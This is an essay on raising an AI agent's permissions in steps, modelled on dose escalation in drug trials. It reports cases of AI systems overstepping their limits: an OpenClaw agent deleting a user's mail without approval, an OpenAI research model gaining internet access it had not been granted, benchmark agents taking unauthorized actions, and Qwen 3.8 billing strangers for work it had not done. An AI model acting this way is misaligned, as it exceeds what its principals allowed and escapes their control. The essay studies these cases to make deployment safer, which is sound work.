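| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | "Hands on": the agent does single tasks when called | Works only with material it is given |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | "Instructions on": the agent advises and people act | Uses safe local tools |
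| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent leads | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision | Reads outside sources |
| 4 | Approver: signs off on consequential actions | "Mind on": people set goals and limits in advance | Makes outside changes that are cheap to undo |
| 5 | Observer: monitors and can intervene | "Mind off": people set policies | Makes outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

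All of these are rankings. Doses can be ranked too, but they are also measured amounts, so an investigator can make one increase as large as the last. The step from consultant to approver can't be set at 40%, because those levels have an order but no measured size.

The five user roles differ in kind. A collaborator (level 2) can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant (level 3) may only be able to pause the agent and request changes. Moving from level 2 to level 3 therefore takes a means of control away from the user, and there is no common unit for comparing that loss with the change at level 4. The scale also leaves out tools, money and network reach.

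Zheng and colleagues combine several settings in each level. Between levels 3 and 4, people stop supervising individual steps and the agent may begin to take irreversible actions. If problems followed, an operator could not easily tell which change had caused them. The refund agent is also hard to place on this scale. Level 3 requires human approval, reversible actions or some means of limiting the damage. The agent sends refunds without approval and the shop may not recover them, so its level depends on whether a $400 daily limit counts as limiting the damage, and careful reviewers could disagree about that. Zheng and colleagues, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, wanted a scale that engineers, lawyers and risk staff could all use, and five broad levels are reasonable for that purpose.

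Scoring autonomy and agency separately avoids some of this trouble. For example, Safin and Balta describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries for a supervisor. It is hard to place on a single scale because it has high autonomy but can only read outside sources. However, any payment puts an agent at agency level 5, so the refund agent has the same level whether its cap is $4 or $4,000. The order of the levels is also debatable when the data are private, because reading a confidential letter is level 3 and editing a draft is level 4, even though the edit is easier to undo.

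*Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent's risk using its potential harm (1 to 10), its autonomy (1 to 5), and its tools, weighted by severity. These scores are less like a dose than they look. At autonomy 1 a person approves every action, at 3 someone reviews the logs daily, and at 5 nobody reviews individual actions. These definitions don't make the step from 3 to 5 equal to the step from 1 to 3, so sums and products of the scores have no clear meaning. The tool score also depends on how many tools the operator has registered, not on how often the agent uses them.

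The most useful definition of "more" comes from Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a proposal tested on a simulated trading system. Its autonomy levels for trading, A0 to A4, are again only a ranking, but Shajari treats autonomy as one dimension among several, alongside permitted actions, resources and limits. Authority *A* is no greater than authority *B* if *A* is no more permissive in any dimension. It follows that

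{requests allowed under *A*} ⊆ {requests allowed under *B*}

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If *A* is looser than *B* in one dimension and stricter in another, neither is greater. A refund agent with a $60 cap and a two-hour horizon has neither more nor less authority than one with a $40 cap and four hours. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because some pairs have no ranking.

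Shajari also separates the ceiling that an agent's principal sets from the authority that current evidence justifies. The lamp shop might be willing to allow refunds of up to $100 eventually, but only $40 today. It should record both figures so that nobody mistakes the ceiling for the current setting.

### Why permissions have no single number

The 3+3 rule needs only a list of dose levels, each at least as toxic as the one below, and doesn't use the amounts in milligrams. An operator can write a similar list for an agent, in which each permission level allows everything the level below it allows. This puts the levels in order but doesn't establish how big each step is or whether a higher level is more dangerous.

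Size is a problem partly because the effects of permissions can multiply. Without the daily limit, the refund agent could lose at most $800 between checks, which is the $40 cap times 20 refunds. Doubling either the cap or the number of refunds would raise that maximum to $1,600, and doubling both would raise it to $3,200. An operator who judged the two changes separately would expect the maximum loss to rise by $1,600, when it would actually rise by $2,400.

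Other permissions are harmful only in combination. For example, an agent can leak customer records only if it can both read them and send information out, such as by e-mail. Scoring each permission separately would miss this risk.

How long an agent runs affects every other setting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that long-running models' persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Safin and Balta conclude that autonomy and agency can't be set independently, because an agent should be able to do less when people have less chance to correct its mistakes.

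Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose the refund agent cannot e-mail customers but can leave notes for an e-mail agent that does. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes counting everything the e-mail agent can do towards the refund agent's autonomy. This is deliberately cautious, since the e-mail agent may ignore the notes, but it can reveal combinations that checking permissions one at a time would miss.

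Trials that combine two drugs face a similar difficulty. A high dose of both is more than a low dose of both, but investigators may not know in advance whether a high dose of the first with a low dose of the second is more toxic than the reverse. A combination of four drugs is therefore a closer parallel for permissions than a single drug.

Investigators normally assume that a higher dose of a toxic drug is at least as toxic as a lower one, whereas an extra permission can make an agent safer. Access to delivery records would help the refund agent recognize false claims that a lamp never arrived. In the incident at Anthropic, Claude turned to a public site only after the upload to the internal drive had failed, so a working connection might have prevented the problem. An operator therefore can't judge which permission level does more harm by how much each one allows, and has to observe the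 agent to find out.

### Granted permission and effective reach

Pharmacologists distinguish the dose a patient takes from her exposure, which is how much of the drug reaches her blood and how long it stays there. Two patients can take the same tablet and have very different exposures because their bodies absorb and clear the drug at different rates. For an agent, the permission granted corresponds to the dose, and its effective reach, or what it can actually do, corresponds roughly to the exposure.

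A permission rule may allow far more than it appears to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does much of its work by running commands in Bash, a program for controlling a computer with typed commands. Users can write an allow-rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking first. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one Bash allow-rule by June 2026. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers this essentially equivalent, since a short Python program can delete files, send data or run other commands.

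Together, about 48% of users had rules that in practice permitted any command, although most of these users had named only a particular tool. This assumes the percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests. If they refer only to users who had written a rule, the share is about 24%. Anthropic published the numbers to support a switch to automated permission checks, which suspend such broad rules while they are on. Even the lower figure would mean that many people's agents can do far more than their lists of permitted tools suggest.

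An agent's technical access can also be wider than its instructions. The lamp shop may tell its agent to refund only damaged lamps but give it a payment tool that can refund anything. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave when they have more access than their instructions allow them to use. The study turned 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions into 286 test tasks. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

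Each task had a list of actions the user had not authorized. The agent could still take those actions in the test environment, but it could also finish the task without them. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agent took at least one unauthorized action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations.

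This is not the rate to expect in ordinary work, because the researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong. They may also have missed some overstepping, since they counted only the actions on each list. The tasks didn't test long unsupervised work, because each run had a five-minute limit. No access controls blocked the unauthorized actions, so the result concerns how agents use access they already have, not whether they can break through a barrier.

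Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.1% of completed runs, so a good result did not show that an agent had stayed within its instructions. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in their material (17.6%), so an operator who guards only against attackers would miss many unauthorized actions.

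The software around the model, called the harness, also mattered. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and in 18.9% in the third. Two agents with the same model and instructions can behave differently, just as two patients can respond differently to the same tablet, so a permission record should name the harness as well as the model.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may well have helped, because the simulated user refused any unauthorized action that an agent proposed. But Zhang and colleagues did not randomly assign agents to ask, so the runs in which they asked may have differed in other ways.

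Unlike a patient, who has no drug in her blood unless she takes it, an agent can gain access that nobody gave it. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access that it had not been granted, which prompted the precautions in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The lamp shop should therefore add a column to its record showing what enforces each setting. If the payment company rejects every refund above $40, that cap holds whatever the agent tries. If the rule against refunding undamaged lamps appears only in the agent's instructions, the shop should assume the agent can refund any lamp, up to $40 per refund.

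## Choosing the first level and the size of each step

The lamp shop's record describes one permission level, but the shop still has to decide whether to start there. Investigators in a cancer trial likewise have to choose a first dose before anyone has taken the new drug.

### The first dose and later steps

The usual first dose is a tenth of the dose that kills 10% of test animals. Because that lethal dose varies by species, investigators use the most sensitive one, according to Simon and colleagues. If 60 mg per square metre of body surface kills 10% of mice and 30 mg kills 10% of rats, the trial starts at 3 mg. This guards against starting too high because one species happens to tolerate the drug well.

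The conventional steps start with a doubling and shrink until they settle at 33%, because the same percentage increase becomes riskier as the dose nears the limit. If the starting dose is 1 and the limit is 10, doubling the first dose leaves plenty of room, but doubling a dose of 7 would give the next patients 14, well past the limit. A 33% step would give them 9.3. The steps still grow in absolute terms, with the first five adding 1, 1.3, 1.7, 2 and 2.3 times the starting dose.

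Steps can also be too small. Simon and colleagues used 40% steps in their simulations partly because patients differ so much, from each other and from day to day, that investigators can't realistically find the right dose more precisely than that. A lamp shop that raised its refund cap from $40 to $42 would need another review and would learn almost nothing from it.

Simon and colleagues describe a proposal for raising doses faster. Researchers would measure how much drug reaches the blood of mice at the dose that kills 10% of them, and use that exposure as the target in people. They could raise the dose quickly while patients' blood levels were far below the target. The method requires a sensitive blood test and works only if mice and people react alike to the same exposure.

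### Evidence before the first live task

Operators can test an agent in a sandbox, a copy of its working environment without real customers or money, much as drug developers test a drug in mice before a trial. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) recommend running complete tasks in a copy as close to the live system as possible and checking what the agent changed along the way, not just its final answer. They prefer pass marks based on many runs because the same agent may handle the same case differently on another day.

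Sandbox tests often miss the conditions that matter most. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered things such as security, speed or handling a failed tool. The refund agent could pass every ordinary test and still pay a customer twice if the payment company's first confirmation arrived late.

Good results in a simulation may not carry over to real work either. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, publishes a simulated vending-machine test called *Vending-Bench 2*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on its leaderboard, finishing a simulated year with about $15,500 on average. When the newer GPT-6.2 Astra ran five real businesses in late 2026, it sold nothing. The tasks were very different, since the real businesses had to find customers within 77 hours, but anyone relying on the simulated result would have expected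 much better.

Operators can also replay past cases. The lamp shop could give its agent last year's complaints and compare its decisions with those of the clerks. The complaints are real, but the customers can't respond if the agent asks for, say, a photograph of a broken lamp. Last year's customers were also dealing with clerks, so none of them was trying to trick an AI system into paying them.

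Running the agent alongside staff fixes part of this. The agent reads today's complaints and writes down what it would do, and a clerk decides each case without seeing the agent's answer, because a clerk who saw it might simply agree. The agent still doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its own decisions, such as a customer who gets one easy refund and comes back for five more.

Just as toxicologists work from the most sensitive species, the shop should base its first level on the worst of these results, not the average. The factor of ten is harder to apply to agents. Toxicologists can check it against dozens of drugs they have given to both animals and people, but operators have no comparable record of sandbox and live failures, so any margin they choose is a guess.

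### From reading to acting alone

Operators can put an agent's permissions in a natural order, from reading to acting alone.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Looks things up and summarizes them | Makes and carries out every decision |
| 2. Propose | Recommends an action | Decides, and carries out the action |
| 3. Act with approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once someone agrees | Approves or rejects each action |
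| 4. Act and report | Acts, then reports what it did | Reviews the work afterwards |
| 5. Act alone | Acts | Steps in only if a problem comes to light |

Huo and colleagues similarly ask organizations to decide which of an agent's decisions need review beforehand, which need it afterwards and which need none. Organizations would set this for each decision rather than for the whole agent, so the refund agent might need approval to send money but not to mark a complaint as resolved.

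Starting with few permissions lets the operator find mistakes while they do little harm. But an operator learns little from an agent that can only read, as researchers do from too weak a first dose, because the agent never handles money. Reviewing every action can also take as long as doing the work, and people may stop looking carefully. A reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found that people at the shop were there to "rubber stamp" the agent's decisions. An operator who relies on such approvals for safety may be worse off than one who lets the agent act without approval on a very small budget.

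The case for starting higher is strongest when mistakes are easy to undo. An agent that sorts copies of family photographs could start at level 4, because the worst outcome is a messy folder. One that sends money or deletes originals should start lower, even if it did well in the sandbox.

Spending authority can then rise gradually, for example from $40 to $56 to $78. Other changes are jumps, such as letting an agent delete messages or moving it from test data to live data. Dropping a clerk's approval is also a jump, but the shop can do it for only one refund in ten, chosen at random. This makes unreviewed mistakes rarer but doesn't reduce the size of each one.

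### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers to handle e-mail, calendars and other chores. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested which messages to archive or delete. In February 2026 she started using it on her real inbox. She again asked it to suggest changes and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

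The agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages without asking. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she called it a "rookie mistake".

In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explains that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the software replaces earlier material with a shorter version.

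Yue had reason to think that her agent was at level 2, where it could only propose actions. But it was able to delete mail, and only an instruction in its working text kept it from doing so. The weeks on the toy inbox showed that the agent followed this instruction while it was in the text, but not what the agent would do once the instruction was gone.

The move to the real inbox also looked like a small step, because the task and the instruction stayed the same and only the amount of mail increased. But the extra mail pushed the software past a threshold, so even a gradual increase can cause a sudden change. Yue might have found the problem safely by filling the toy inbox with as many messages as the real one.

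Yue made this diagnosis herself and wasn't sure it was complete. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but she wondered whether she had missed one. If she had, the size of the inbox may have mattered less.

Afterwards the agent wrote a rule into its memory to show its plan and get approval before acting, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The rule is better than nothing, but it is another written instruction, and agents can lose track of those. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the San Francisco shop's agent forgot a staff policy it had written itself. If OpenClaw had been given read-only access to Yue's mail account, it could not have deleted anything, even if it forgot its instructions.

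### Project Vend and its successors

Anthropic and Andon Labs have given agents real businesses since early 2025, and the money and powers involved have changed several times.

| Experiment | Money | Human involvement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one (2025) | A small shop's balance | Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as wholesaler | Lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two (2025) | The takings of several small shops | A person checked purchases | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
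| Andon Market (from April 2026) | $100,000 | People approved decisions | About $60,000 left by September |
| Make Me a Million-Bench (December 2026) | $1,000 for each of 15 businesses | No help allowed | All 15 lost money |

In phase one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices, searched the web and chatted with customers. Under its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and it was not to order far more than the machine could hold. Its e-mail tool could not send real e-mail, and it was not told that its wholesaler was Andon Labs, so it could do less than its instructions implied.

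The agent still lost money. Anthropic reports that its biggest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than they cost. Employees also talked the agent into discounts and free goods. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. A tighter limit on purchases would not have prevented most of this, because the agent was charging too little for what it sold.

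Phase two used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent gained a web browser and access to customer records, and it could see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. But it had no way to pay for purchases itself, a limit meant to ensure that it always checked with a person first. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

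It is hard to say which change helped most. Anthropic gives much of the credit to making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, but the model, the tools and the instructions also changed, and the customers were getting tired of haggling. A drug trial that changed the patient, the drug and the dose together would have the same problem.

Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways, but this probably didn't help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents were built on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

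In April 2026 Andon Labs took a much larger step. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna a credit card, internet access and $100,000. Luna hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). By September, sales were well below the cost of running the AI model, which a cap on purchases may not limit.

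A café in Stockholm, run by an agent built on Google's Gemini, followed within weeks. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the agent bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering, although the café has no stove. When staff pointed this out, the agent suggested using a high-speed oven, and staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that by early May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

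The latest test gave the models less money and no help. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a debit card and the ability to create further agents. The rules included easy refunds and a ban on contacting strangers to sell to them (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The results below are from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

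| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little, spending just $65 per business on advertising. An agent that hardly uses its permissions has few chances to go wrong, so Astra's small losses are weak evidence that it could handle a bigger budget. But the budgets did limit the damage, and the 15 businesses together lost about $2,700 of their $15,000. An operator who wants to remove approval would be sensible to cut the budget at the same time.

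### Official guidance

Official advice generally favours starting small. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them once they are in use. The Singapore Government Technology Agency's separate framework lists an agent's capabilities, such as how it interacts with other systems, to help decide how widely to deploy it.

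In 2026 guidance called Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services, several national cybersecurity agencies warn of failures that spread from one agent to another. That is a good reason to keep an agent's connections to other agents off at the first level, even if each agent has passed its own tests.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the rules for a drug trial. It requires anyone testing a high-risk AI system in real conditions to register the test, get participants' consent and have a plan for withdrawal. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, and even if it did, its operator would still have to choose the size of each step.

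### A ladder for the refund agent

The lamp shop can estimate the size of each step from the most it could lose in refunds:

worst loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

The ladder below uses invented but plausible figures. Level 4 is the setting already in the shop's record.

| Level | What the refund agent may do | Daily cap | Days until someone notices | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
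| 1. Read | Summarizes complaints and orders for a clerk | $0 | – | $0 |
| 2. Propose | Recommends a refund or a refusal; the clerk sends any money | $0 | – | $0 |
| 3. Act with approval | Prepares refunds of up to $40; the payment company releases each one after a clerk agrees | $200 | 1 | $200 |
| 4. Act and report | Sends refunds of up to $40; a clerk reviews them after 20 refunds or four hours | $400 | 2 | $800 |
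| 5. Act alone | Sends refunds of up to $56; nobody looks until the fortnightly accounts | $560 | 14 | $7,840 |

The table's level 3 figure is for a case where a careless clerk approves everything but someone spots the missing money at the end of the day. The level 4 figure allows two days for someone to notice, because a clerk who looks several times a day can still miss the problem, and customers who get money they aren't owed seldom complain.

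The last step, from level 4 to level 5, is by far the largest. It adds $7,040 to the worst loss, compared with $600 for the step from level 3 to level 4, and makes the worst loss almost ten times as large. This equals about seven of accelerated titration's 40% steps taken at once. The daily cap rises by only 40%, and the rest of the increase comes from the longer wait before anyone notices. Even if the cap stayed at $400, the worst loss at level 5 would be $5,600.

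The $4,000 limit on total spending in the shop's record helps here, because it would stop the agent on the eighth day at level 5. The shop could also split the step by keeping the $400 cap and reviewing less often. If the time until someone notices a problem went from two days to four and then to eight, the worst loss would double each time, to $1,600 and then $3,200.

The shop can use the same $4,000 to choose a starting level. A tenth of it is $400, so level 3 would be a reasonable first level with real money, and level 4 would be too high. Levels 1 and 2 give the agent no direct control over refund money, and the shop can use them to run the agent alongside its clerks. Dividing by ten is a convention borrowed from cancer trials. A shop with thin margins might prefer to divide by twenty, which gives $200 and would still allow level 3.

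The table counts only refunds, but the agent can do harm in other ways. At level 1 it can already read private letters, and at level 2 it can persuade a clerk to refuse a refund to a customer whose lamp arrived broken. A spending cap also doesn't limit harm that involves no spending. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each agent had $300, an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. One agent, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, at least 40 times its budget. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. The refund agent has no tool for sending invoices, but if the shop gave it one, the table would no longer show the worst-case losses.

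## Raising the same agent or starting a new one

Suppose the refund agent spends a month at level 3, where a clerk approves every refund, and nothing goes wrong. The lamp shop can now move that agent up to level 4, along with everything it has stored about past cases, or start a fresh copy of the same software at level 4. A standard cancer trial gives each higher dose to new patients, while accelerated titration also lets existing patients move up. A patient's identity is clear in a trial, but there are at least four ways to define what counts as the same agent, and how much evidence the clean month provides depends on which one the shop chooses.

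### What counts as the patient

| The patient | What a clean record shows | What starts a new record |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that training sets and all copies share | The model has behaved well across many users and jobs | A new model version or any retraining |
| One running agent with its memory | This agent, with these notes, has behaved well so far | Clearing or condensing the memory |
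| One deployment: agent, tools and workplace | This combination has coped with this shop's cases | A new model, prompt, tool or kind of task |
| The agent and its user | The two of them together have avoided harm | A new clerk, or the same clerk checking less carefully |

If the model's weights count as the patient, the record is the longest available but the least relevant. A popular model may have handled millions of requests without serious trouble, but few of them involved refunds for lamps. The software around the model, called the harness, also affects its behavior. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same model exceeded its instructions more often in one harness than in two others.

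A running agent is more like a patient, because it has its own history. But it can in effect become a different patient without anyone deciding to change it. By Summer Yue's account, this happened to her OpenClaw agent when it lost the instruction to wait for her approval, although its weights and access stayed the same.

The shop gives permissions to the deployment, but some permissions change the deployment itself. Raising the refund cap from $40 to $56 changes only the dose. Adding a tool for writing to customers also raises the dose, but it is closer to adding a second drug than to giving more of the first, because the agent has never done that job and its record on refunds is little guide to how well it will write to them.

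If the patient is the agent and its user together, the clerk earned part of the clean record, and the move to level 4 changes the patient by removing the clerk's check. Say the agent proposed 500 refunds at level 3 and the clerk rejected 20 of them. No money was paid out wrongly, but at level 4 those 20 refunds would have gone out.

The deployment is probably the best choice for deciding on permissions, as long as the shop also records what the agent has in memory and who checks its work. But if every change to the deployment counted as a new agent, correcting a typo in the prompt would send the agent back to level 1. The shop therefore has to decide beforehand which changes count, much as investigators define a dose-limiting toxicity before the trial.

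### A thousand copies

Simon and colleagues' model of toxicity separates a patient's lasting sensitivity to the drug (*b*) from the variation in her response between courses (*e*). Copies of an AI model share their weights, so they share much of whatever corresponds to *b*.

The trial behind the 26-patient example shows how much this could matter. The standard deviation was 0.62 for *b* and 0.90 for *e*. Among 1,000 unrelated patients, both kinds of variation average out. If investigators could make 1,000 copies of one patient, only *e* would average out, and every result would reflect that one person's sensitivity. For estimating how the average patient reacts, *n* copies are worth

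*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

unrelated patients, where *ρ* is the share of the total variance that comes from *b*. Here *ρ* = 0.62² / (0.62² + 0.90²) = 0.32, so 1,000 copies are worth about 3.1 patients. A million copies would still be worth about 3.1. The right value of *ρ* for agents is anyone's guess, and it surely differs between kinds of mistake.

However, the lamp shop may care only about the model it uses, not the average model. For that model, 1,000 copies are good evidence if they have already met the conditions that the agent will meet later. The main danger is a shared flaw that nothing has yet triggered. The model might, for example, treat any forwarded e-mail from a manager as an order to pay. A thousand copies could handle ordinary complaints for a year without showing this flaw, then all fail in the week a fraudster discovers it.

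Differences between patients also give investigators warning. In *A Population-Based Clinical Trial of Irinotecan and Carboplatin*, Lau, Huynh and Johl (2009) raised the dose within each of 50 patients until the patient had a dose-limiting toxicity or left treatment. Individual limits ranged over all eight dose levels, from 100 to 350 mg of irinotecan per square metre. When limits vary that much, the most sensitive patients fall ill while most others are still well, so investigators have time to stop. Identical copies of an agent in identical conditions have no sensitive minority, so trouble can begin in all of them at once.

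Real deployments still differ in their prompts, tools, stored notes, customers and clerks. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so even two identical copies can treat the same complaint differently. A chain of lamp shops would therefore learn more from ten copies in ten unlike branches than from a thousand in one branch. Checks by an agent built on a different model would also help, since the shopkeeper and chief executive agents in Project Vend shared a model and many of its weaknesses.

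The chain could also avoid raising every copy's permissions on the same day. In the trial described in *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial*, investigators wait at least 72 hours after one patient's first dose before another patient starts at the same level. They chose that interval because it is long enough to reveal the most dangerous expected reaction. An agent's operator seldom knows how long a serious flaw would take to appear, but even a week's delay between copies would keep a shared flaw from reaching all the branches at once.

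### Dose and time rise together

When a subject's dose is raised in steps, the subject has also been on the drug longer by the time the dose is high. FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), an international guideline also known as ICH E4, calls this design forced titration when every patient moves through the same series of rising doses. By itself, the design cannot separate the effect of a higher dose from the effect of more time on the drug or a larger total dose, no matter how many subjects are studied. The guideline adds that forced titration gives poor information on side effects, because many of them depend on time.

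The lamp shop would have the same problem. Suppose it sets the cap at $40 in March, $56 in April and $78 in May, and the share of mistaken refunds rises from 2% to 4%. The higher cap may be attracting dishonest claims. Or customers may have learned what to say, or the agent's notes may have filled up with bad precedents, in which case the share would have doubled even if the cap had stayed at $40.

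Time can also make a higher level look safer than it is. Many side effects appear early and fade as treatment continues, so the FDA warns that raising a patient's dose step by step can make low doses look worse than they are. Similarly, an agent's early problems all count against its first level. Selection adds to the effect, because only patients who tolerate one dose go on to the next, so those who reach the top dose tolerate the drug unusually well. A chain that promotes only its best-behaved agents would find level 4 safer than it would be for an average agent.

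The guideline's partial remedy is a placebo group over the same period. For an agent, the obvious comparison is a second copy that keeps the $40 cap. If the copy's mistake rate also rose, from 2% to 3.5%, the higher cap would account for only about half a percentage point of the increase.

The shop can copy the running agent, including its memory, which a drug trial can't do with a patient. It can then raise the cap for one copy only and send each new complaint to one of the two at random. Both copies start with the same history and handle complaints from the same pool of customers over the same weeks. So although copying makes a large number of clean runs less impressive, it also allows a better-controlled comparison than any drug trial can make.

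The shop could go further and use a cross-over design, in which each subject takes several doses in random order. This separates the effect of the dose from the effect of time, but it requires subjects to return to their starting condition between doses, which patients often don't. The shop can reset an agent by restoring a saved version of its memory, although customers will still remember last week's refunds.

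The pharmacologist Lewis Sheiner nevertheless argued for raising doses within patients. A trial that gives each patient one fixed dose shows the average response but not how individuals differ, which doctors need to know when they adjust a dose. Sheiner, Hashimoto and Beal (1991), in *A simulation study comparing designs for dose ranging*, simulated three designs. Dose escalation clearly beat fixed-dose groups and was generally only a little worse than the cross-over design. Dose escalation also resembles ordinary medical practice, so a trial that uses it can include ordinary patients.

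Sheiner's argument and the guideline conflict less than they seem to. Sheiner and colleagues were studying how well a drug works, and they raised the dose only when a patient's response was inadequate. According to Simon and colleagues, Sheiner recommended titration for conditions that stay stable over time. According to the guideline, a good statistical model can still recover useful information from such trials. The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the model to separate the effects of dose and time.

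Fast escalation makes that separation harder. In Simon and colleagues' formula, carry-over from earlier courses has the same effect as a larger current dose. The table gives the multiplier when *a*, the weight on earlier doses, is 0.24.

| Course | Dose stays the same | Dose doubles each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 1.21 |

At a constant dose, the patient gets steadily worse, so investigators would naturally suspect carry-over. If the dose doubles each time, the extra effect soon levels off near 1.24, and investigators could easily conclude that the drug is just slightly stronger than they thought. To find out whether an agent's problems build up, an operator should therefore keep its permissions constant for a while and see whether its mistakes increase.

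### Harm that builds up

Simon and colleagues found substantial cumulative toxicity in only three of their 20 trials, and the schedule seems to have mattered as much as the drug. Two of the three tested pyrazine diazohydroxide in single doses every three weeks. Patients' bone marrow recovered slowly, and the investigators eventually lengthened the gap to between four and six weeks. Another trial of the same drug, which used the longer gap from the start and divided each dose over five days, showed almost no cumulative toxicity. The remaining one of the three gave flavone acetic acid weekly, and none of the other four trials of that drug showed cumulative toxicity. Harm seems to have built up when the next dose came before the body had recovered from the last.

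Dancey and colleagues report that investigators took these 20 trials as evidence that cumulative toxicity is too rare to justify forbidding intra-patient escalation. The trials are weak support for that conclusion, because only 9.5% of the patients ever moved to a higher dose. Lau and colleagues raised doses much more often and saw no obvious cumulative toxicity, even in patients who tolerated more than four increases in a row. But those patients were the hardiest in the trial, and the median patient had only three courses of treatment.

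Many side effects arrive late. In *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities*, Postel-Vinay, Collette and colleagues pooled 54 trials of targeted drugs with 2,084 patients. They counted 936 severe toxicities in the first course and 1,087 in the next five combined. Each later course therefore had fewer on average than the first, but 18.6% of all patients had their first severe toxicity after the first course, when the usual period for counting dose-limiting toxicities had ended.

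*Delayed adverse events in phase I trials of molecularly targeted and cytotoxic agents* (Welsh, Spicer and Sarker, 2018) found the same pattern in 127 patients at one British centre. Among those who had a grade 3 event, about 60% had their first one after the first course, both on targeted drugs and on combinations that included older cell-killing drugs. Late harm need not be cumulative, since a patient who stays in a trial longer has more chances to fall ill, but the problem is the same for someone deciding whether to raise a dose. Investigators still often count only severe events in the first course, according to *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, a recent review of trial designs.

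### The Rennes trial

In January 2016, the drug BIA 10-2474 killed one healthy volunteer and put five others in hospital in Rennes, France. The Portuguese company Bial had developed it to block the enzyme FAAH, mainly for use as a painkiller. The French medicines agency, ANSM, asked a group of experts to investigate, and their *Minutes of the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC) meeting* (2016) describe what had happened before the accident.

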